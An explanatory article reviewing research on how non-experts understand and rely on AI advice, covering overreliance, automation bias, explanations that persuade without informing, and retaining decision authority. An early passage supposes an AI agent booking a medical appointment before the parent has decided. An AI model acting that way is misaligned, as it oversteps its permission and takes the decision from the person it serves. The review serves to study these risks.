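# Presenting AI suggestions to non-experts so that they understand them and make the decision themselves

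## What does it mean to understand an AI suggestion and keep the final say?

AI systems that answer questions in ordinary language, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, now give advice on matters that people used to take to a doctor, a lawyer, a bank or a relative. Many of the people who ask are lay users, meaning they have no professional training in the subject. They receive a suggestion, which is a proposed answer or course of action that they are free to refuse. Research on how people handle such suggestions draws on psychology, human-computer interaction and older work on aircraft and industrial plants. It deals with two related problems: whether people can tell good advice from bad, and whether the decision really remains theirs.

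Suppose a two-year-old has a fever at two in the morning, when the doctor's office is closed and the hospital is forty minutes away. His parent types his temperature and symptoms into a chatbot and asks whether he needs a doctor. The answer is that he can probably stay at home for the night, with plenty to drink, but should see a doctor at once if he becomes hard to wake or has laboured breathing.

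Questions of this kind are common. KFF (2026), a US health-policy research organisation, surveyed 1,343 American adults in February and March and found that 32% had asked an AI tool about their physical or mental health in the past year. Sixteen percent of all adults had used one to help decide whether to see a doctor or seek medical care, and 9% had discussed personal mental health concerns with one. Most users (65%) said that wanting a quick answer was a major reason. But 19% cited the cost of seeing a provider and 18% the lack of a regular provider or an appointment, and for some of them the chatbot was probably the only adviser available. In May, KFF (2026) asked 2,480 adults a different question and found that 29% used AI for health information at least once a month, up from 17% in June 2024. The February and March poll asked about adults' own health, so it may leave out parents who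 ask about a child.

### Four parts of one decision

Before acting on the chatbot's answer, the parent has to understand what it proposes, judge whether it is right for this child, and choose what to do. The parent also has to remain able to reverse that choice if the night goes badly. A parent can fail at any one of these and still manage the others.

A parent who, unlike a nurse, does not know what laboured breathing looks like may still agree with the answer, set an alarm for six and go to bed. The advice may be sound, and the parent may be right to think so, since most childhood fevers pass. Nobody applied any pressure, and the parent could still drive to get help. Yet the parent has approved a plan without being able to recognise the condition it depends on, and an app that recorded a tap on "I understand" would still log the decision as informed.

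A parent can understand every word of an AI suggestion and still misjudge whether to follow it. For example, if the child takes a medicine that weakens the immune system and this never came up in the conversation, the parent may freely accept a suggestion that is wrong for that child.

People can also lose the final say even when they understand and agree with a suggestion. This can happen with an AI agent, a system that carries out actions, such as booking or sending messages, as well as advising. If the parent has connected an agent to the family calendar, it might book a morning appointment before the parent has answered. The parent may find the booking sensible and may be able to cancel it, but did not decide to make it.

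Whether a decision can be reversed depends mostly on circumstances outside the conversation. A parent who stays at home can still leave for the hospital at four, so the decision remains open for a while. But if the illness was getting worse, the parent can't recover the lost hours. A decision is consequential if its bad outcome is serious or hard to reverse, and the outcome here could be both.

A person has the final say when they can really accept, change, refuse or undo what the AI proposes, and know what is at stake. A signature or a click is not enough. Having the final say does not guarantee a good decision, and it is not always needed for one. A parent who blindly obeys a good chatbot, for example, will often decide well.

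### Reliance, and how it goes wrong

Reliance means acting on AI advice, and researchers measure it by what people do. Trust is an attitude, usually measured by questionnaire, and it may not match behaviour. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that a person may trust a system little and still have to rely on it. This is roughly the position of the parent outside office hours. People also sometimes trust a system without relying on it. In the KFF poll, 69% of those who had used AI for physical health advice trusted AI tools at least a fair amount for reliable health information, but that figure does not measure how many would act on a particular answer.

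Overreliance is following AI advice when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right, as when the parent dismisses a correct answer and takes a mildly ill child to the hospital unnecessarily. For a fever, overreliance is clearly worse, but if the chatbot rightly urges a hospital visit, the parent who refuses takes the greater risk.

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis favour a stricter definition, in which the person must be able to tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. Under this definition, someone who accepts everything from a very accurate system is not relying on it appropriately, even if the results are good.

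Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary information, even when that information is correct. It is only one cause of overreliance, so the term should not cover every case. A parent who sees that their child is limp but follows a chatbot's wrong advice anyway shows automation bias. A parent who follows the same advice with no contrary information has also overrelied, but needs different help.

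### The judge-advisor experiment

Much of the evidence on advice comes from a single experimental design, the judge-advisor system. A participant, the judge, first gives an answer alone, then sees the advice, then gives a final answer. The recorded first answer lets researchers see how far the advice moved the person. Where the answers are numbers, they usually express the movement as the weight of advice:

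weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a homeowner guesses that a repair will cost 400, an AI system estimates 600, and the homeowner settles on 550. The homeowner has moved 150 of the 200 between the first guess and the advice, which gives a weight of 0.75. A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, 0.5 that they moved halfway towards it, and 1 that they adopted it fully. People overshoot the advice in about 6% of cases, according to *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*, and researchers commonly count those values as 1. If the advice equals the first guess, the weight is undefined because calculating it would mean dividing by zero.

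*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved 32% of the way towards the adviser's estimate when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. That description was the only feature that independently predicted the overall weight people gave to advice. Age and gender had no effect. Bailey and colleagues treat a weight of 50% as rational because averaging independent, well-meant estimates usually improves accuracy. By that standard, people appear to discount advice somewhat. It would be rash to apply this benchmark to a lay user and an AI system, because their knowledge is rarely equal and moving halfway may be far too little or far too much.

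An average weight can also hide how a person uses advice. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024) explain in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* that a person who ignores the advice 70% of the time and adopts it fully the other 30% has a mean weight of 0.3 without ever compromising. They had 89 people estimate the proportions of blue and orange in a moving display over many trials, with advice from a machine. Simple averaging described the participants best, although some gave the machine's estimate more or less weight the further it was from their own. The parent with the feverish child is choosing between two options and can't average them. For such decisions, researchers count how often people switch to the advice.

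### Why right and wrong advice need separate counts

The homeowner's 0.75 measures how much influence the suggestion had, but not whether that influence helped. If a fair price for the repair is 580, the homeowner's error fell from 180 to 30, but if a fair price is 420, it rose from 20 to 130.

The same gap appears in yes-or-no decisions. Suppose an AI system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 right. One user accepts every suggestion. A more selective user accepts 90% of the right suggestions and 10% of the wrong ones. Both finish with 90 correct answers. Now suppose the system gets only 60 right, perhaps because the questions have moved to a subject it handles less well, and both users keep the same habits.

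| | Accepts everything | Accepts 90% of right and 10% of wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, system right on 90 of 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Suggestions accepted, system right on 90 of 100 | 100 | 82 |
| Correct answers, system right on 60 of 100 | 60 | 90 |
| Suggestions accepted, system right on 60 of 100 | 100 | 58 |

Final accuracy with the better system doesn't distinguish these two people. Their overall acceptance rates differ (100 against 82), but a score of 82 doesn't show whether the refused suggestions were right or wrong. Someone who refused 18 right suggestions and accepted all the wrong ones would also score 82. Separate acceptance rates for right and wrong advice are needed to show who would be safe with the weaker system. In practice, how often people follow wrong advice varies a good deal with the task and the system.

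*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) measures appropriate reliance only in cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's, because when the two agreed from the start, the final answer does not clearly show reliance. Relative AI reliance is the share of these cases in which a person who began with a wrong answer switched to correct advice. Relative self-reliance is the share in which a person who began with a correct answer kept it despite wrong advice. A parent who rightly planned to leave for the hospital but stayed home after reading the chatbot's answer lowers relative self-reliance. *Explain To Decide* (2023) gives an ethical reason to record the first answer. After a bad decision, it matters whether the advice led the person to abandon a correct answer or the person would have been wrong without it.

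These measures have limits that affect most of the evidence on lay users. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 reported overreliance and only 8 underreliance, so researchers know more about misplaced acceptance than about misplaced refusal. Seven experiments simulated the AI. Twenty asked participants for their own answer before showing the advice, but a parent who goes straight to the chatbot may never have formed one. The measures also cover only judgement, not understanding or whether a choice could be undone. A participant who accepted suggestions with a high confidence score and refused the rest might do very well without understanding any of them.

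### Cockpits, control rooms and homes

This concern is much older than chatbots. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes industrial control rooms where engineers installed automatic control because it did the job better than the operator, then left the operator to check that it was working. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called overreliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse". *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit.

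The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier distinguished two errors that automation bias may produce. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not flag it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong directive without checking it, or despite contrary signs. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment in which 80 students did a simulated flight task, some of them with a monitoring aid. Overall, students with the aid handled about 89 of the 100 events correctly, compared with 84 for those without it. But of the six events that the aid failed to flag, they missed 2.4 on average, compared with 0.2 for students who had never had an aid. They also followed most of the aid's wrong directives, although they knew that their gauges were always accurate.

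A parent at home has no training for the task, no written procedure and no colleague to check with, but it is unclear how much each of these would help. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews made omission and commission errors as often as people working alone, and that training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. A second adult at home may therefore offer less protection than one would hope.

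The lack of knowledge seems more serious. Bainbridge observed that someone monitoring a complex operation must know what correct behaviour looks like, which takes special training or special displays. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates her point that unskilled supervisors would not know what they were looking at or what to look for. Skitka's students could at least check their gauges, whereas the parent can check only a thermometer and how drowsy the child is. In KFF's May poll, 44% of adults were not confident that they could tell true from false health information from a chatbot. People who used AI for health at least monthly were more confident than the rest (69% against 51%), but the poll did not test whether they were better at telling true from false.

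A professional can supply some of the missing knowledge afterwards. In KFF's earlier poll, 58% of those who had used AI for physical health advice said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider, and 42% of those who had used it for mental health said they followed up with a mental health professional. The others have to learn mainly from their own experience. Love and colleagues showed their participants the true answer after every trial, but a parent who follows advice about a fever sees only whether the child gets better. Most fevers pass whatever the parent does, so recovery is little evidence that the advice was good.

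## How readily do people follow AI advice that is wrong?

A parent can learn little about the advice from a child's recovery from a fever, so the best time to catch a wrong suggestion is before acting on it. Researchers have tested how often people catch such suggestions by giving them deliberately wrong AI advice. Most people who ask for the advice accept it, but fewer seem to when they can check the answer themselves or when a mistake costs them money.

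### Puzzles with a secretly unreliable chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven short puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. A puzzle of this kind might ask what a cup costs if a kettle and the cup cost £11 together and the kettle costs £10 more than the cup. The answer is 50p, but many people say £1, which would make the kettle £11 and the total £12.

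The first experiment had 359 participants in a university laboratory. Of these, 121 worked alone, and 238 had a chatbot (GPT-4o) on the screen that they could consult or ignore. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short rationale. Participants could then type any answer they liked.

Participants with the chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its advice 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. The figures for the chatbot group include puzzles on which they never consulted it. People with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers than people working alone (77.0% against 65.3%), and those whose chatbot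 was wrong more often were not reliably less confident.

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over a limited task, such as a sum to a calculator, but keeps control of the problem. They counted surrender whenever a person consulted the chatbot and followed a wrong answer, but did not observe how much the person thought. The count may therefore include people who reasoned for themselves and made the same mistake. That could easily happen, because the chatbot's wrong answer was always the one people are tempted to give when working alone.

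Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 points across all puzzles, but people consulted the chatbot on only 52.8% of the puzzles where it was wrong. If the advice affected only those, accuracy on them fell by about 27 points. People accepted about 80 of every 100 wrong answers they consulted, and by this rough estimate, about 27 of those replaced a correct answer. Most of the other 53 probably went to people who would have got the puzzle wrong anyway.

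An older experiment avoids this difficulty. In *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), participants had to pick out a terrorist from a group of suspects. Almost nobody who worked without AI advice chose suspect C. When the researchers said that an AI had identified C, 35% of participants chose that person, saying they trusted the AI not to make mistakes. The advice must account for nearly all of that 35%. The task was very different, but the figure is much closer to 27 than to 80.

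### What the follow rates would mean for a more accurate AI

Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong half the time. Suppose that an AI system is right 90% of the time, and that people follow right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the first experiment. Of 1,000 answers that they consult, 900 are right and 100 are wrong:

right answers rejected = 900 × 0.073 ≈ 66

wrong answers accepted = 100 × 0.798 ≈ 80

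The assumption that the rates stay the same is a strong one, because people who found a system usually right might well accept more of its suggestions, including the wrong ones.

Under that assumption, these people would make at least 146 mistakes on questions with a single correct answer. Someone who accepted everything would make only 100. Their scrutiny would catch about 20 wrong answers, at the price of 66 right ones. If p is the share of the AI's answers that are right, rejection does as much harm as good when

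0.073 × p = 0.202 × (1 − p)

which gives p ≈ 0.73. Above that level of accuracy, people who discriminated this poorly would score better by not discriminating at all, even if every wrong answer they rejected led them to the right one.

This is a reason to help people tell right answers from wrong ones, since general suspicion would do them more harm than good. That doesn't mean a parent should accept every answer, because one wrong answer about a child who needs a hospital could matter more than 66 unnecessary trips.

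### When an answer is available, fewer people say "I don't know"

The parent's third option is to admit that the question is beyond them and telephone someone. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested how AI advice affects that choice in five experiments with 3,132 people. Everyone got the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that the AI model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

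In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and those who could consult it declined 6%. The live model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with recorded answers. This time, participants without AI declined 44% of the questions, and those with access to it declined 3%.

In the later experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the last experiment, the advice appeared beside every question whether or not participants asked for it.

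| Experiment | Pay for accuracy | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request, 812 people | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Advice on request, 812 people | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Advice on request, payment rule shown at every question, 843 people | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Advice on request, payment rule shown at every question, 843 people | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
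| Advice shown automatically, 853 people | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Advice shown automatically, 853 people | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with AI gave more answers but fewer correct ones, so some must have given up correct answers that they knew or could have guessed. In the experiment with 812 people, Marcoccia and colleagues asked participants how confident they were. On a scale from 0 to 100, those working alone averaged 29.6 without pay and 37.7 with pay, while those with AI averaged 75.9 without pay and 73.5 with pay.

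Money made people more careful with the advice. They asked for it less often (4.53 times out of six instead of 5.27, in the experiment with 843 people) and were right more often when they had it. They still did much worse than people without AI. By the averages in that experiment, a paid participant would lose about 3 cents over the six questions working alone and about 36 cents with AI available.

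The participants' confidence may have been a sensible guess about AI in general that happened to be wrong here, rather than carelessness. Nobody had warned them that the model was unreliable on this subject, and language models often answer questions about films correctly. When Marcoccia and colleagues put the questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, those models were frequently right, although all three failed on the hardest question. The participants also couldn't tell from the answers that the model was unreliable, because its answers were as fluent and specific as correct ones would have been. Nobody has yet tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the advice is usually right, though this would do less harm.

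### Advice that people can check against what they see

People answering a film question have little to check the advice against, but in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026), the evidence was on the screen. The researchers asked 295 people to judge whether each of 80 faces was a photograph of a real person or a synthetic image, and showed a prediction beside each face. Half of the predictions were wrong. Some participants believed the predictions came from an AI, others from people.

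With supposed AI guidance, participants' judgements matched the prediction on 30.5 of the 40 faces where it was right and 17.9 of the 40 where it was wrong. Pearson and colleagues conclude that people used the guidance strategically, which seems too generous. People who judge such faces without guidance are right about 67% of the time, so they would agree with about 27 of the right predictions and 13 of the wrong ones by chance of their own judgement alone. Compared with that baseline, participants made around four more correct judgements when the guidance was right and nearly five fewer when it was wrong. They resisted most of the wrong advice, but apparently because they could judge the faces themselves, and there is little sign that they knew when to follow the guidance.

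Overall accuracy was 66%, practically the same as without guidance. People who said they always used the guidance scored 62%, and those who said they never used it scored 70%. Pearson and colleagues also cite a face-matching experiment in which people working with a simulated recognition system did worse than the system alone. They overturned some of its correct answers and failed to overturn its mistakes, as in the calculation for 1,000 answers above.

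### Time pressure, incentives and personal traits

Shaw and Nave tested the effect of time pressure in a second experiment with 485 people, about half of whom had 30 seconds for each puzzle. Everyone could use the chatbot on all the puzzles except one, which served as a comparison. On that puzzle, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, the limit cut accuracy from 80.0% to 71.3% when the chatbot was right and from 20.4% to 12.1% when it was wrong. So people with 30 seconds and correct advice did much better than people with unlimited time and no advice.

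The time limit had no clear effect on how often people followed wrong advice (74.6% without it, 72.3% with it). It does seem to have made rejecting the advice less useful, because people had little time to work out the right answer themselves. Across the three experiments, people who consulted a wrong answer replaced it with the right one about 20% of the time, but only 6% of the time under time pressure.

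In a third experiment with 450 people, some earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and immediately learned whether they had been right. They still accepted more than half of the wrong AI answers they consulted, but they rejected 42.3%, compared with 20.0% in the group without pay or feedback. They also followed right answers slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

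The design doesn't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Marcoccia and colleagues paid people without telling them the right answers, which is closer to life at home, where a mistake may do harm but nobody tells people whether they were right. In those experiments, pay raised accuracy with AI by only 5 to 7 percentage points. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but it is reasonable to suspect that feedback accounted for much of the combined effect.

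In Shaw and Nave's experiments, trust in AI was the trait most consistently associated with following the chatbot when it was wrong. Participants who trusted AI more also consulted the chatbot more often. Those with higher fluid intelligence, measured with a two-minute reasoning test, resisted wrong advice better in the laboratory experiment, but the test did not predict who would follow the chatbot's advice in the time-limit experiment. People who enjoy effortful thinking were also more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, though in the laboratory this seems to have been partly because they consulted it less. When they did consult it, they followed its advice about as often as anyone else.

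Pearson and colleagues similarly found that people with more favourable attitudes to AI were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones when they believed that the guidance came from an AI. Trust in other people showed no such link among those with human guidance. *Passing the Buck to AI* (2025) reports that people who are usually more vigilant when making decisions spent longer on the AI's explanations. All of these findings are correlations. A parent can't quickly become more intelligent. Trust is probably easier to change, but lowering it in general would also make people refuse good advice.

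### Aversion and appreciation

Some people do refuse good advice from machines. In *Algorithm aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, even when avoiding them is an error. Logg, Minson and Moore found almost the opposite in *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), where people preferred algorithmic to human judgement. According to Shaw and Nave's summary of this work, aversion tends to appear after people have seen an algorithm make a mistake, and appreciation tends to appear in structured tasks.

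Whether people see the mistakes therefore matters a good deal. Participants in the film experiments could get six wrong answers in a row without ever finding out, so those mistakes couldn't reduce their trust in the AI. Shaw and Nave's third experiment is harder to explain this way. Participants saw the chatbot fail repeatedly, yet they followed its right answers more often than the group without pay or feedback did, possibly because they could rework each puzzle and decide case by case. Someone who can't check individual answers can respond to a visible failure only by trusting the system less in general, which is roughly what algorithm aversion is.

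Two studies, one by Shaw and Nave and one by Marcoccia and colleagues, compared people who had an AI with people who had no adviser, so their results can't show that people defer to machines more than they would to a confident stranger. Pearson and colleagues did make that comparison and found no significant difference in how often people agreed with the guidance or in how accurate people were.

Some people also avoid AI advice, which an average over all participants doesn't show. In the time-limit experiment, 170 of the 485 participants used the chatbot once or never. Wrong advice did them little harm because they hardly saw any, and without a time limit they solved 51.5% of the puzzles. The regular users solved 80.0% with right advice and 20.4% with wrong advice, which averages about 50%, so they gained nothing from a chatbot that was wrong half the time. If it had been right nine times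 out of ten and their habits had stayed the same, they would have solved about 74%, well above the people who avoided it.

### From quizzes to decisions with personal stakes

The answers did not affect any of these participants' lives. Someone who copies a film fact from an AI without much thought may not do the same with advice about a child's breathing. *Do people appropriately rely on AI advice?* (2026), a review of experiments on reliance, argues that the field has largely overlooked realistic decisions.

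The effect of small payments suggests that people take more care when more is at stake, but 10 cents is a much smaller stake than a child's illness. Fear and fatigue might also make people less careful. Colin Holbrook and colleagues at the University of California, Merced, had robots give people random advice in simulated life-or-death decisions. Lab Manager's *Study Shows People Place Too Much Trust in AI* reports that the advice swayed participants even though they knew that the AI had limited abilities and could be wrong. This makes it less likely that the seriousness of a decision is enough to protect people from bad advice, though the simulated deaths had no real consequences for participants.

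*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, provides better evidence about real problems. In the study, 2,302 British adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a health, work or relationship matter of their own, and 75.6% of these said two to three weeks later that they had followed the advice. Among people with the most severe problems, 62% said so. The rate did not differ reliably between low-stakes and high-stakes advice, which the researchers judged by how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming the proposed action was.

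These figures are self-reported and shouldn't be taken too literally, since 59.5% of the comparison group also reported following the chatbot's advice, even though they had only chatted about their hobbies. More importantly, the advice was mostly sound. Only 0.09% of all messages were potentially harmful, and a filter caught those before anyone read them. The experiment therefore shows that many people will act on AI advice about their own lives, but not how many would notice if the advice were bad.

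Some evidence suggests that people notice when AI advice is badly justified. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment in which Landes and colleagues varied how well an AI justified its moral advice and found that people seldom adopted the badly justified advice. Most adults have practice weighing moral reasons, so this may be a kind of advice that lay users can check for themselves. The finding is less reassuring about wrong advice that comes with a good justification.

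*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) applies the idea of cognitive surrender outside the laboratory, to students' maths work. It reports that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on problems and the knowledge they retained. Many apparently handed over the work even though their own learning was at stake. But a loss of learning is gradual and easy to miss, unlike a child getting sicker overnight.

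The comparison between the faces and the films is probably the most useful one for understanding the situation of the parent with the feverish child. The parent could notice a wrong answer from the little they can observe, just as people could see from a face that a prediction was wrong. But on the medical facts behind the advice, the parent is like someone asked about a film they have never watched, and the experiments suggest that they will usually accept the answer and feel more certain because of it.

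## Do explanations help people tell good advice from bad?

If people accept wrong answers because they can't check them, an obvious remedy is to show the reasons too. An explanation can be a written argument, a highlighted part of a picture, a set of similar cases or a link to a source. Designers of "explainable AI" hope that people will notice faulty reasons and reject the advice. For example, the parent of the feverish two-year-old might read that the child can stay at home because he is drinking normally, remember that he has drunk nothing since lunch, and call the hospital.

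The rival account is that people take a fluent explanation as a sign of a good answer, whether or not the reasons are sound. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. One participant said they could rely on an answer more when ChatGPT gave more explanation. If explanations work as their designers hope, people should follow right advice more often and wrong advice less often, whereas if explanations mainly persuade, people should follow both more often.

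Much depends on how often a wrong answer comes with an equally convincing explanation. Suppose an AI system is right five times out of six, so the odds that any answer is right are 5 to 1. Suppose also that a reader finds 90% of the explanations for right answers convincing, but only 30% of those for wrong answers. After a convincing explanation, the odds are

5 × (0.90 / 0.30) = 15 to 1

If the reader finds 90% of the explanations for right answers convincing, and 90% of those for wrong answers, a convincing explanation leaves the odds that the answer is right at 5 to 1. The reader may feel more confident but has learned nothing about whether the answer is right.

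### Judging moles with four kinds of explanation

The most detailed test with lay users is *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. The researchers asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Participants first studied a standard checklist of warning signs, such as asymmetry and irregular borders, and did two practice questions. Each then judged 12 photographs, both with and without the AI's verdict. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was right on 10.

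Everyone who saw the AI's verdict saw it in one of four formats. One group got only the verdict and a confidence figure. A second group also got a heat map of the areas that influenced the verdict, and a third got three similar photographs with the same diagnosis. The fourth group got a short list of reasons written by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can process images.

A separate image classifier made the diagnosis. The researchers gave that diagnosis to GPT-4V, whether it was right or wrong, with instructions to explain it briefly and list only criteria GPT-4V was certain of. Wrong diagnoses therefore came with confident explanations. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions may have made the tone more confident.

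Overall, the AI raised participants' accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%, but they would have scored 83.3% by copying its every verdict. Nearly all of the improvement came from harmless moles, where accuracy rose by about 11 points, while accuracy on melanomas hardly changed.

| What people saw | Change in accuracy overall | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and confidence figure | +4.8 points | +8.6 | −14.6 |
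| Verdict with heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Verdict with similar photographs | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Verdict with written reasons | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The formats that helped people more when the AI was right also harmed them more when it was wrong. The explanations seem to have persuaded people to follow the advice much more than they helped people check it. An explanation that helped people check the advice would have increased the gain and reduced the loss, and none of the three formats did both.

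People probably followed the AI more when they read GPT-4V's reasons than when they saw only its verdict. The total swing between right and wrong advice was 34.5 points with written reasons and 23.2 points without them (p = 0.03). The sizes of the benefit and the harm are less clear, because the larger gain from right advice and the larger loss from wrong advice could each be due to chance (p = 0.18 and p = 0.11).

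Participants also seem to have had trouble judging the quality of the reasons. Three dermatologists rated each explanation for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, written reasons raised participants' accuracy by roughly 9 to 11 points more than heat maps or sets of similar photographs did. Reasons that a specialist would have found weak apparently still made people more confident in the AI's verdict.

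The reasons given for wrong verdicts were seldom entirely made up. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that the mole's two halves differed in shape. Participants had just studied a checklist that included asymmetry, so this would have sounded right to them, but a dermatologist would know that some harmless moles are also irregular.

### When written reasons do more good than harm

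The results allow a rough calculation of when the written reasons are better than the bare verdict. They add 4.8 points of accuracy when the AI is right (13.4 − 8.6) and remove 6.5 points when it is wrong (21.1 − 14.6). If p is the share of verdicts that are right, the two effects cancel when

4.8 × p = 6.5 × (1 − p)

which gives p ≈ 0.58. Above about 58%, written reasons produce more correct answers on average. That doesn't mean that people should consult an AI that is right 58% of the time. By the same method, it must be right about 61% of the time before its verdict with written reasons beats no AI at all, and about 63% of the time for the bare verdict.

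This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. In 1,000 photographs, an AI that is right on 10 out of 12 gives about 833 right verdicts and 167 wrong ones. Compared with the bare verdict, written reasons would then produce about 40 more correct answers on the first group and 11 more errors on the second:

(833 × 0.048) / (167 × 0.065) ≈ 3.7

The written reasons raise average accuracy, but they do more harm than good if an extra error is more than about 3.7 times as harmful as an extra correct answer is beneficial. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the threshold would be about 14.

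For moles, the harm depends on the kind of mistake. Someone who mistakes a harmless mole for melanoma may lose sleep and make an unnecessary appointment, but missing a melanoma may mean losing months of treatment, which is surely more than 3.7 times as bad as an unnecessary appointment. An AI that gives written reasons could still be worth having if most of its mistakes were false alarms, but it might not be if it often missed melanomas.

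All these figures depend on the assumption that the effects stay constant as the AI's accuracy changes, which is as strong here as it was for Shaw and Nave's puzzles. The 4.8 and 6.5 points are also uncertain, so the thresholds are only rough guides.

### What doctors did with the same kinds of explanation

Xu and colleagues also gave 153 primary care physicians a different and much harder task, which was to type in up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph. The conditions included Lyme disease and a rare skin lymphoma. Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was correct only 11.5% of the time. The AI, which was right on about 79% of these cases, raised their accuracy by 21.5 percentage points.

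Written reasons helped the physicians least (17.7 points) and a verdict without an explanation helped them most (25.8 points), although this difference could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy barely changed, whatever explanation they saw.

Xu attributes the contrast to how the two groups used the explanations. He says in Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a non-expert may use the same explanation to form an initial opinion. He adds in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from his university department, Columbia DBMI, that for less experienced people the explanation may become part of the evidence that convinces them.

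This is plausible, but the physicians' steady accuracy supports it less than it seems to. They were so rarely right without AI that wrong advice could change few correct answers. If a physician replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis, their accuracy would stay the same. Lay participants started at about 70% accuracy, so wrong advice could lower their accuracy much more.

The 320 medical students who did the physicians' task offer a better comparison. They relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong, which suggests that clinical experience offers some protection against over-reliance. But physicians also deferred more to the AI when they saw its verdict before making their own diagnosis.

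Even specialists seem to benefit only modestly from explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, adding explanations to the AI's predictions raised the average accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% to 82.7%. Thirty-four of them improved, 20 did worse and 22 stayed the same.

Xu and colleagues classed lay participants as fully deferential if they answered incorrectly on both cases where the AI was wrong. These participants had been less accurate before they saw the AI (65.8% against 72.5%). This raises the worry that the people who most need help are also the easiest to mislead, but the difference partly follows from the definition, because less skilled people would get both cases wrong more often even if they ignored the AI.

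### Sources and self-contradictions

A link to a source, unlike a written argument, gives the person somewhere else to look. Kim and colleagues compared the two in an experiment with 308 American adults. Each participant answered eight questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question, they saw an answer from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. Some answers came with an explanation written by ChatGPT, some with three links to sources, some with both, and some with neither.

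| What came with the answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

People who saw only an answer agreed with it more often when it was wrong than when it was right. This happened because Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong without help, so the wrong answers tended to be ones that participants already found plausible.

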